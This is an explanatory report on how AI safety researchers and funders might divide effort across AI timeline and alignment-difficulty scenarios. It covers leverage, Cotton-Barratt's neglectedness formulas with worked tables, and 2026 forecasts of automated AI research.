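# Allocating AI safety effort across timeline and alignment-difficulty scenarios

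## The allocation problem and its terms

AI safety is the work of preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, above all by escaping human control. The people who do this work and the donors who fund it do not know when AI will become powerful enough to transform the world, or how hard it will be to make such systems reliably do what their developers intend. Each combination of answers (such as soon and hard, or late and fairly easy) is a scenario, or world. The allocation problem is how to divide labour and money among these scenarios without knowing which one is real.

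The allocation problem arises because there are too few people to do everything. METR, which evaluates what AI models can do and how dangerous they are, has about 30 potentially valuable projects but only enough staff for one or two a quarter, according to Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026), *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*. At that pace, finishing them all would take roughly four to seven and a half years. If the critical moment comes in two years, METR will have finished only eight to sixteen, so it matters a good deal which projects it chooses.

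### Work for two years and work for twenty

Some safety work is useful regardless of when AI arrives. Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on* (2026), judges that work on US government policy is of this kind. The value of much other safety work depends on the arrival date.

If AI arrives in two years, today's leading companies will very probably build it, with techniques close to current ones. Policy work inside those companies can then matter a great deal, as Delaney points out. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, includes another example: detailed plans for reducing risk with methods that engineers could apply immediately. It also includes investing in the leading AI companies, since over a longer period their valuations may crash or rivals may overtake them.

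If advanced AI takes twenty years to arrive, outreach to high-school and college students looks more worthwhile, because a seventeen-year-old recruited today would be thirty-seven by then, compared with nineteen if it took two years. Supporting a candidate for a state legislature makes sense because junior offices can lead to influential ones. Building up a safety field in China also makes sense, since that would take many years and Forethought thinks China's attitude to safety is more likely to matter if AI comes late.

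Work that is slow to produce results can have large effects. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years earlier and not knowing what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field he was trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments seek them out. Anyone who counted only the first two years of results would have judged Dafoe's effort to be worth almost nothing.

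Guessing wrong about when AI will arrive can waste effort in either direction. Student outreach does little if AI arrives before the students graduate. A plan built around today's models may be useless in 2046, since the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, did not exist nine years before Ord wrote. But Forethought notes that researchers who aim at an early arrival also build a community that can turn to other problems if AI comes late. Putting off all the slow work until the date is clearer could leave too little time for some of it.

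The difficulty of making AI safe also affects which work to choose. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* is a plan for an imaginary AI developer called Magma, which expects AI to be able to do AI research within three years but does not know how hard safety will be. An all-out attempt to shut down AI development is most promising if making powerful AI safe is very difficult. The attempt appeals less to Magma because it cannot be sure that this is the case.

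### Timelines, difficulty, takeoff and doom

A *timeline* is the time until a stated AI milestone. Forecasters need to state the milestone because they use the same word for quite different events. Ord uses "transformative AI" for systems capable enough to change civilisation. He offers three alternative marks of it: AI could take over from humanity if misaligned, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. In the discussion of *Broad Timelines* on the forum LessWrong, a reader reasonably objected that these three could happen years apart, and that a careful forecaster would give each its own probability distribution.

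A more precise milestone, and the usual one in this debate, is the full automation of AI research and development, when AI systems can do all the work of improving AI without human researchers. Forethought compares scenarios in which this happens by the end of 2027 ("short"), 2035 ("medium") and 2045 ("long"). Dates are safer than these labels because the labels' meanings change over time. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) proposed an early formal model of the problem and used "soon" to mean AI within two decades. That meant by 2035, which is now the medium case.

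People will make some of the decisions that shape AI's long-run effects well before AI research is automated and others well after, so that milestone is not quite a deadline. In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin (2026) therefore proposes that planners estimate the spread of years over which the important decisions will happen. *Decision importance* is the share of those decisions that falls in a given period.

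*Alignment difficulty* is how much good work people must do before advanced AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, has described a spectrum from very easy to impossible, and *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* expands it into a more detailed scale. Nobody knows where on the spectrum the problem lies. Olah sees research as raising the chance of a good outcome by dealing with one stretch of the spectrum after another.

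*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The main reason to think it could be fast is a feedback loop in which AI systems that do AI research produce better AI systems, which do better research. In the interview with Qureshi, Todd suggests that each company could then run the equivalent of about ten million researchers and might make five years of progress in one. A slow takeoff would give governments and companies time to notice problems and respond. It would also leave a period when human-level AI systems, still under control, could do safety work.

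*Takeover risk* is the probability that AI systems permanently take control from humans. *P(doom)* is broader. It is one person's probability that AI will, by any route, cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

People mean different things by figures for doom. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano, an alignment researcher, put the "doominess" of AI alignment at around 10%, by which he meant that failure to align AI makes the future 10% worse in expectation. He added that he had made the number up. The figure measures expected loss of value, so a one-in-five chance of losing half the future's value would give the same 10% as a one-in-ten chance of losing all of it.

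Christiano thought the figure was higher if AI comes soon, which is more useful for allocation than the overall figure. An overall P(doom) is an average across scenarios. Someone whose estimate is 12% might put the risk at 12% in every scenario, or at 5% in a scenario with 80% probability and 40% in one with 20% probability. The average is the same either way, so it can't be used to decide which scenario to work on.

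### Likely, dangerous, or open to change

Three questions about a scenario are easy to confuse: how likely it is, how bad it is if nobody does anything extra, and how much extra work changes it. Someone who says "AI will most likely arrive in the 2030s, so we should plan for the 2030s" is treating an answer to the first question as an answer to the third. Someone who says "If AI comes next year we are in terrible danger, so that is the case to work on" is doing the same with the second question. Delaney observes that the likelihood of different timelines has received far more attention than where people can have more impact.

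The answer to the third question is called *leverage*, the expected good that an extra unit of effort does if a given scenario is the real one. Multiplying leverage by the scenario's probability gives its *impact weight*. Someone choosing between projects should compare impact weights.

Take two worlds and a project suited to each, at equal cost.

| | Probability of the world | Cut in takeover risk there | Contribution to expected risk reduction |
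|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 80% | 0.1 percentage points | 0.08 points |
| World B | 20% | 1 percentage point | 0.20 points |

World A is four times as likely as world B, but the project for world B does two and a half times as much expected good. That project would remain the better choice until the probability of B fell to about 9%. A person can therefore consistently believe that AI will probably come late and still work only on the scenario in which it comes early. One commenter on *Broad Timelines* took roughly this position. The commenter agreed with Ord that the range of credible dates is wide, but thought most people should focus on short timelines.

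The table does not include the default danger of each world. If takeover risk is 5% in A and 40% in B, as in the earlier example, the sums stay the same. If it is 99% in B, and the situation is so bad that the project removes only a tenth of a point, B's contribution drops to 0.02. Danger does matter indirectly, because it limits how much risk a project can remove. No project can remove a full point of risk from a world that has only half a point. Danger may also indicate how easily effort can change the outcome, which is the idea behind the success curves that some writers use.

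The table also gives equal value to preventing a takeover in A and preventing one in B. If the future saved in A were two and a half times as good as the one saved in B, the projects would tie. Forethought's account of leverage allows for such differences by multiplying the reduction in takeover risk by the value of the future if no takeover happens.

### Kokotajlo's question

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, posed an early, informal version of the problem to LessWrong readers in November 2020: *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* (The copy on the Effective Altruism Forum is dated 5 November.) His own timelines had been shortening, and he was rethinking his priorities. He wanted to know which general considerations, apart from how probable each timeline was, should push people towards plans for one or the other.

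He gave neglectedness as an example. If AI comes soon, less safety work will have been done before the results are needed, so each extra person may count for more. He was "very unsure" how the considerations balanced, though in the discussion he leaned towards giving short timelines somewhat more weight than their probability alone justifies.

One of Kokotajlo's replies in the LessWrong thread, about warning shots, shows how quickly the three questions get mixed up. Warning shots are AI incidents alarming enough to prompt action while there is still time. He supposed that humanity had a 1% chance of success without them and a 10% chance with them, and wrote that he would then probably do more good by focusing on the worlds with warning shots. He compared the hopeless worlds to one in which a black hole is heading for Earth, which he could not rule out but had no reason to plan for.

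Kokotajlo's conclusion depends on how much good work raises the chance of success in each world, which the two percentages don't show. If good work multiplies that chance by, say, 1.1, it adds one percentage point in the hopeful world and a tenth of a point in the bleak one, and Kokotajlo is right. If it adds half a point in both worlds, the only reason to favor one is that it is more likely to be the world we are in. Kokotajlo was using the chance of success, which answers the second question, as evidence about the third.

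### Who is deciding

Another participant in the same discussion objected that Kokotajlo's "we" was too vague. Kokotajlo had argued that his community would have less influence in long-timeline worlds because the centre of AI development might move to Asia. The participant replied that one person's influence is such a small part of the American total that the two can move independently, just as GDP growth is a poor guide to one person's salary. Kokotajlo answered that his ideas reach important people through a chain of acquaintances, and that his chains were far shorter in the United States than in China. Neither fully conceded, but the participant was right to ask who is choosing, because different people and institutions have different amounts of leverage in the same scenario.

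How much a researcher can affect each scenario depends on their skills, seniority and contacts. An alignment specialist at a leading AI company can affect what happens next year, while a high-school student almost certainly cannot but may be able to do a great deal in 2040. Delaney concludes that the specialist should concentrate on very short timelines and the student on longer ones, even if they agree exactly on the forecast.

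Funders are limited by the work available to fund. They cannot train experienced researchers in a few months, and Forethought doubts that they could spend tens of billions of dollars well on a 2027 timeline. Given more time, organisations can grow enough to use the money. A slower takeoff might also let donors pay for large amounts of safety research by AI systems. Forethought therefore tentatively suggests that well-placed people who can start work now should focus on short timelines to reduce takeover risk, and that funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035.

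The figures in the two-world table describe one more small project, but the field as a whole is large enough to change them. If everyone moved to world B, they would use up the best projects there and go on to weaker ones. Once the best remaining project in B cut risk by less than 0.4 points, its contribution would fall below 0.08, and the next person would do better to work on A, provided A still offered a project worth a tenth of a point. So a single researcher may reasonably put everything into one scenario while the field, using the same probabilities, spreads its effort over several.

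## A formula for comparing early and late AI

Cotton-Barratt, at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford, put neglectedness into a formula and asked whether it could outweigh the lower probability of AI arriving early. Five years later, Kokotajlo raised neglectedness as a reason to favour early scenarios.

He compared the problem of making AI safe if roughly human-level AI comes within twenty years (S, for "soon") with the problem of making it safe if such AI comes in the fifty years after that (L, for "later"). He left out the possibility that AI takes more than seventy years, because present work would then matter less. The S problem favours direct research, such as finding ways to give a machine human values, even if researchers have to guess what kind of AI they will face. The L problem leaves time for recruiting.

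### Why each doubling of effort counts the same

To estimate how much one more researcher adds, Cotton-Barratt needed a relation between effort and the chance of success, which he had worked out in an earlier essay, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He supposes that a problem has a fixed difficulty, meaning that a certain amount of work solves it completely and any smaller amount achieves nothing. Nobody knows exactly how much work a problem needs, but people can estimate it fairly well for some problems, such as giving every child a laptop. For others, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a precise description of human values, they cannot estimate it to within a factor of ten.

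In the simplest version, the difficulty is equally likely to lie in any order of magnitude between a lowest plausible value *a* and a highest plausible value *b*. The chance that a total effort *x* is enough is then the share of that range, counted in orders of magnitude, that *x* has covered:

chance of success = ln(*x*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

Differentiating with respect to *x* gives the effect of one extra unit of work:

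added chance of success = 1 / (*x* ln(*b*/*a*))

Suppose that solving alignment could take anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, with each of the four orders of magnitude equally likely. Returns to effort are then logarithmic: each tenfold increase adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 7.5. One more researcher-year adds about 0.011 points if the field will do 1,000 in total, and a tenth of that if it will do 10,000.

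In this model, the total that matters is the number of researcher-years completed by the day the solution is needed. The order of the work makes no difference, so a researcher-year done today adds one to that total. Someone working today should therefore care how much work other people will do later.

The even spread is only an approximation. Cotton-Barratt recommends it when nobody could be more than 30% sure that the difficulty lies in any particular tenfold range. (The example above meets this condition, with 25% in each range.) If people have already done *x* units of work without success, they can rule out the lower difficulties, so the next unit has a somewhat better chance of success than the formula gives. That chance is still roughly proportional to 1/*x*. It is also roughly proportional to 1/*x* if one starts from complete ignorance of the scale of the problem, which leads to a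 different curve called a Pareto distribution.

The approximation fails when people know something definite about the difficulty. Part of a task may be routine work of known size, which sets a minimum for the total effort. If the field cannot reach that minimum before AI arrives, one more researcher adds nothing, even if few others are working on the problem. Or a slow method may be certain to work, in which case the chance of success jumps when total effort reaches the amount the method requires. The problem may also be impossible. A LessWrong reader raised this possibility by asking how long to practise before a Harry Potter spell works. Cotton-Barratt replied that one should multiply the value of the work by the probability that success is possible at all.

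He also treats all effort as alike, but real researchers choose among approaches. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models this choice. A failure may mean that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard, and the researcher has to weigh persisting with that approach against the effort of thinking of a new one. Two fields that had done the same amount of work could then have quite different chances of success.

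Alignment may also be a collection of problems with no single threshold. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, another essay in the same series, Cotton-Barratt argues that this leads to much the same curve. Suppose the problems in a field range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with about the same number of problems in each, and that the hard ones are no more valuable on average than the easy ones. If people solve the easiest first, each tenfold step in difficulty takes about ten times as much work as the last and yields about the same benefit. The argument fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others, so the single-threshold model is a better fit for someone who thinks alignment depends on a single breakthrough.

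### Counting only the direct effect

With the curve in hand, Cotton-Barratt could compare the two problems. The expected value of extra work on a problem is the probability of facing it, *p*, multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it. That chance is proportional to *n*/*r*. Here *r* is all the relevant work that people will have done on the problem by the time AI arrives, and *n* is how relevant work done today will prove to be. The value of extra work on the soon problem, divided by the value of extra work on the later one, is therefore:

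*p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S)

The relevance ratio will usually be above one because people have a better idea of what will help against AI that comes soon. It corrects for what Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, calls nearsightedness. The last ratio, unlike the others, has L on top because more total work makes each extra unit less useful.

That last ratio measures neglectedness. Under logarithmic returns, halving the total work that a problem will receive doubles the value of an extra unit of work. Cotton-Barratt had found the same pattern in a December 2014 essay on the value of research. In that essay, the benefit of extra spending is *kB*/*z*, where *B* is the benefit of a solution, *z* is the spending so far and *k* measures how tractable the problem is. This formula matches the informal checklist of scale, neglectedness and tractability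 that the charity evaluator GiveWell and 80,000 Hours were using to choose causes.

Tractability usually has the smallest effect of the three, because the calculation uses only the logarithm of the remaining work. Cotton-Barratt gives fusion research as an example. He guesses that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that success would be worth $1 trillion a year, and that there is an even chance of success by the time the world has put in 100 times as much as it has so far. An extra dollar then has an expected benefit of about $22. If he had guessed 10,000 times instead of 100, the expected benefit would only have halved, to about $11.

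For the same reason, the formula for S and L has no term for how hard each problem is. The appendix of Cotton-Barratt's report includes one, but it changes the result by just a factor of two, even if the difficulty of one problem might span six orders of magnitude and that of the other only three. This holds only if both problems are feasible. A problem that is probably impossible, or that nobody could solve in the time available, is a bad choice however neglected it is.

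Cotton-Barratt then asked colleagues at the institute for estimates. Eight estimated the ratio of probabilities after a discussion. He also collected five estimates of each of the other ratios, made without discussion.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
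| Total work by the time AI arrives, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done up to 2015, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

A probability ratio of 0.22 means that AI is about four and a half times as likely to come later as it is to come soon. If it is certain to come within the seventy years, the chance that it comes soon is 18%. Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the soon problem is worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one, even though AI is much less likely to come soon. This result is mostly due to the factor of ten for total work. Without it, the product would be 0.33, and extra work on the later problem would be worth about three times as much as extra work on the soon one.

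### Counting the work that early work brings in

The direct calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt thought this assumption was false. A good paper can draw people into a field, and they may draw in more. His second model goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that the work on each problem grows exponentially, in proportion to the work already done, so anyone who makes the total 1% larger today leaves it 1% larger when AI arrives.

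Under logarithmic returns, making the total 1% larger adds the same chance of success whether the total is a thousand researcher-years or a million. The date of arrival therefore drops out, and so does *r*. What matters is how large a percentage one unit of work adds today, which depends on *h*, the amount of work that people have done so far. The ratio of values becomes:

*p*(S)/*p*(L) × *h*(L)/*h*(S)

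The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem is now worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the earlier one.

A made-up field that fits the medians shows where the two results part. The amounts are in researcher-years.

| | Soon problem | Later problem |
|---|---|---|
| Work done so far | 100 | 300 |
| Total when AI arrives | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| One extra year now, if it brings in no other work | adds 0.1% | adds 0.01% |
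| One extra year now, if it grows with the field | adds 1% | adds 0.33% |

Without growth, an extra year on the soon problem adds ten times as large a share as an extra year on the later problem. With growth, a year spent on the soon problem turns into ten years of work, while a year spent on the later problem has longer to multiply and turns into 33. This reduces the soon problem's advantage from a factor of ten to a factor of three, which is too little to make up for its lower probability.

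The growth formula also has no relevance ratio, and this difference accounts for the later problem's entire lead. Leaving the ratio out makes sense if a badly aimed paper recruits people as well as a well-aimed one, since the recruits can do better-informed work later. If badly aimed work also recruits less well, the 1.5 belongs in the growth formula too, and the result is 0.99, a tie.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He thought the growth model was biased towards later work, since real fields do not grow exponentially for seventy years and much of their growth has causes other than past work. He also treated the two fields as separate, although people working on one may move to the other, and he was unsure which way this skewed the result. Neither model allows for the possibility that other funders see a problem getting attention and take their money elsewhere.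 In the December 2014 essay, he had guessed that extra spending might attract other funders in the medium term and displace them in the long term.

The two models together imply his conclusion that, if the case for working on the later problem depends on growth, people who work on it should choose projects largely for their power to attract others. A technical result that nobody builds on is a poor use of effort if AI is fifty years away.

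### Averages and ratios

Each of these numbers is uncertain, so a planner choosing between the two kinds of work needs to compare their expected values. The planner should average the value of soon work over all the possibilities, do the same for later work, and only then divide one average by the other, because averaging the ratio itself can give a meaningless result.

Suppose there are two equally likely scenarios. In the first, soon work is worth 10 and later work is worth 1. In the second, the values are swapped. Both kinds of work have an expected value of 5.5, so they tie. But the ratio of soon to later value is 10 in the first scenario and 0.1 in the second, for an average of 5.05, which looks like a strong case for soon work. The ratio of later to soon value also averages 5.05, which looks like an equally strong case for later work. Health economists have met the same problem in estimating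 cost-effectiveness. *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty* (Stinnett and Paltiel, 1997) concluded that averaging ratios is internally inconsistent and can lead to wasteful choices, and that one should divide the averages instead.

The term for total work needs similar care, because the value of an extra unit depends on 1/*r*. Suppose that if AI comes soon, the field will have done either 100 or 1,900 researcher-years of work, with equal odds. One more year would add 1% in the first case and about 0.05% in the second, or roughly 0.53% on average. That is about five times the 0.1% it would add to the average total of 1,000. The possibility that little work will have been done therefore greatly raises the expected value of an extra year. Cotton-Barratt notes that the ratio of total work should strictly be a ratio of the expected values of 1/*r*. Multiplying medians of separately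 guessed ratios, as he does to reach 3.3, is only a rough substitute.

### How far other estimates move the answer

The researchers at the institute disagreed widely, so the next table recalculates both models using the estimates least and most favourable to soon work. It also includes milder sets, which use the second-lowest or second-highest guess for each ratio. Cotton-Barratt published only the median and range for the ratio of probabilities, so that ratio stays at 0.22 in the milder sets. Numbers above 1 favour soon work.

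| Estimates used | Direct effect only | With growth |
|---|---|---|
| Least favourable to soon | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Mildly unfavourable | 1.1 | 0.33 |
| Medians | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Mildly favourable | 8.8 | 1.4 |
| Most favourable to soon | 153 | 17 |

The extreme rows combine the most lopsided guess on every question, and probably no single person held all of those guesses. They still show that the figure of 3.3 is far from conclusive. With the estimates least favourable to soon work, later work comes out ahead by eight to one on direct effects alone. With the most favourable estimates, soon work comes out ahead even in the model that Cotton-Barratt thought was biased against it. He said that swapping one colleague's numbers for another's might reverse the conclusion, and suggested that better estimates would be worth some effort because so few people had tried to make any.

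He was more confident that neither problem is several orders of magnitude more valuable to work on than the other. If so, an unusually good project on either problem will often be a better choice than an ordinary project on the other.

If the other medians are held fixed and AI is certain to arrive within seventy years, the direct model favours soon work when the probability of early AI is above about 6%, and the growth model favours it when that probability is above 25%. The choice of model therefore changes the answer only for people whose probability lies between those figures, as the institute's median of 18% did.

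### If returns are not logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt warns in his appendix that the results of both models depend quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns. Under that assumption, ten times as much total work makes an extra unit exactly a tenth as useful, which produces the factor of ten in the direct model. If extra work never lost its value, that factor would disappear, and work on the later problem would be three times as valuable as work on the earlier one. Work on the two problems would be equally valuable if ten times the total work made an extra unit about a third as useful.

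Some of the examples in *The law of logarithmic returns* come close to this. Cotton-Barratt modelled a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with researchers dividing their effort equally among the unsolved ones. As total work rose from 200 to 1,000 units, the return on an extra unit fell to about a quarter of its earlier value, compared with the fifth that logarithmic returns predict. With that rate of decline, soon work would still be ahead by about 2.4 to one in the direct model. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, when most of the problems were solved, the return fell by a factor of only 1.4, compared with a predicted 2. If returns fell that slowly throughout, soon and later work would be almost exactly level.

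He doubted that real fields behave like this. The returns hold up in his example because the researchers run out of problems and concentrate on the few that remain, whereas in most fields more work tends to raise new questions. With 200 problems instead of 100, the return fell by a factor of 1.9 over the same stretch, close to the prediction. Alignment in 2015 looked much more like the start of a field than the end of one, so this departure from the prediction seems a weak reason to reject his result. But returns might fall slowly for other reasons, and he argued for the logarithmic curve from ignorance about the problem, not from measurements of safety research.

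### The 2015 estimates seen from 2026

Cotton-Barratt wrote in 2015 that almost everyone agreed AI was much more likely to come after 2035, his twenty-year line, than before it. That claim fits poorly with a 2012–13 poll by two of the institute's own researchers, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, the median expert gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Human-level AI meant a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

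Linear interpolation between those dates gives a chance of about 39% by 2035 and a little over 50% for the following fifty years. The ratio is then about 0.7, three times the institute's median. With the other medians unchanged, work aimed at early AI is favoured by about eleven to one on direct effects and by two to one with growth. Only 31% of the experts replied to the poll, so it is not strong evidence about AI, but anyone who had used its numbers in 2015 would have reached the same conclusion with both models.

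Most forecasters now argue about the dates that Cotton-Barratt treated as the unlikely case. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median as mid-2028 for the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Ord's forecast in *Broad Timelines* is much broader, with a median of 2038 for transformative AI.

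The balance of effort may have shifted too. Cotton-Barratt suspected that people would neglect early scenarios for fear of looking foolish, since twenty years spent preparing for an unlikely event will usually seem wasted. Ord now thinks that professionals working on AI risk lean heavily towards early arrival, and may even be betting on it. If he is right, the early scenario is less neglected than it was, and the factor of ten for total work may be too high today.

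People still disagree about whether the field should have put growth first in the meantime. In January 2026, an editor of the Effective Altruism Forum revived discussion of Ord's 2014 paper and asked readers this question. One replied, without much confidence, that the community should have grown more over the past decade at the expense of research, because it still lacked the talent and power its problems require. The same reader called the decade a marked success.

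Cotton-Barratt chose the twenty-year line because strategies seemed to divide there, and said that others could move it without changing the structure of the analysis. Suppose a planner today draws the line at the end of 2028, gives a 25% chance to AI before then and 75% to AI afterwards, and keeps the relevance ratio of 1.5. The first two factors multiply to 0.5, so considering only direct effects, work aimed at early AI is more valuable if the later problem will receive more than twice as much work in total. The other 2015 medians don't help in judging whether it will, because they were guesses about a much smaller field and different periods.

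## How likely each scenario is

The 25% chance of early AI in that example is close to a real forecast. Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Ord's *Broad Timelines* in March 2026. He gave about a 25% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated in under two and a half years (by about September 2028), and a 50% chance that this would happen in under five. By November, the *AI 2027* forecasters thought that a similar milestone would probably arrive in 2027, eleven years before Ord's median for transformative AI. Impact weights depend on the probability given to each period, so the choice between these forecasts can make a weight several times larger or smaller.

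### Forecasts of automated research

Greenblatt warned that his stated figures mostly reflected his own reasoning, and that his distribution was a bit wider, with a slightly later median, once he deferred to other experts. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%. That fits the figures he gave Ord, but he described his guesses as unstable, and this one was nearly double his earlier estimate of around 15%.

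The newest detailed forecast is the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which predicts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. It is slightly easier to reach than full automation, because a company could prefer AI alone to humans alone while its human staff still contributed something. All the forecasters now think the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave the superhuman researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

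The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so a planner has to adjust it for the chance that someone does. If the milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown big enough to prevent that, the probability to use in the impact weight is 48% (0.6 × 0.8).

The forecasts that Ord collected earlier in the year are much more spread out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in early 2025 that AI comparable to a country full of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a cofounder of the research group Epoch AI, gave a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, with a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years. Ord's own 80% interval ran from three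 to 100 years.

These people were forecasting different milestones, which accounts for some of the spread. But Ord also cites surveys in which thousands of AI researchers answered the same question about when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Even their combined forecast had an 80% interval running from years to centuries.

Ord argues that anyone who gives a narrow range of dates must think that well-informed people who disagree are almost certainly wrong. The argument is a little weaker than it was in March, because the forecasts he collected predate the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's forecast. It still has force because outsiders have not seen most of that evidence. A planner who trusts the November forecasters and Ord equally, and takes them to give 60% and 5% chances of automated research by the end of 2027, should use a probability of about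 one third.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). During the eleven-week assessment, METR staff reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

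The public part of METR's case uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the reason. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers reported "signs of life" to METR.

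If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it adds about 0.7, so AI by itself makes progress roughly 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use. In their own model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive. They then extrapolated from the recent evidence in several ways.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
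|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

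The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent because they all rely heavily on data about Anthropic. If those data were misleading, all the dates would be wrong. The paper says the staff reports may be too optimistic, and its model gives later dates if it must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that for AI progress to double in pace, AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. A doubling may therefore be compatible with full automation being a year or so away, even if it sounds too small. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) A model's capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If each supplied half of past growth, and compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve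 three times as fast to double the overall rate of growth.

Better software requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes for simplicity that the two matter equally, so tripling the pace of software progress with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Her range for the increase in labour is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up.

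If Cotra is right, AI is already doing a large part of the work. But under her assumptions, doubling the pace of software progress again would take four times as much labour, even if ideas don't get harder to find. A forecast of 2027 therefore depends on AI adding labour extremely quickly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough it was.

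METR's estimate of the acceleration is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. If AI accounts for 80% of that smaller acceleration too, it makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so 1.3 would have given Greenblatt little reason to change his dates. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress with a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model. The acceleration becomes clear when METR adds the unreleased models.

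Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement, but they can see that METR was willing to disagree with the company. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

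OpenAI's figures point in the same direction, but they measure how often its agents complete research tasks. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that the agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models. These percentages don't translate directly into a rate of progress, because staff may hand over the tasks that suit AI, and the work they keep may determine how fast research moves.

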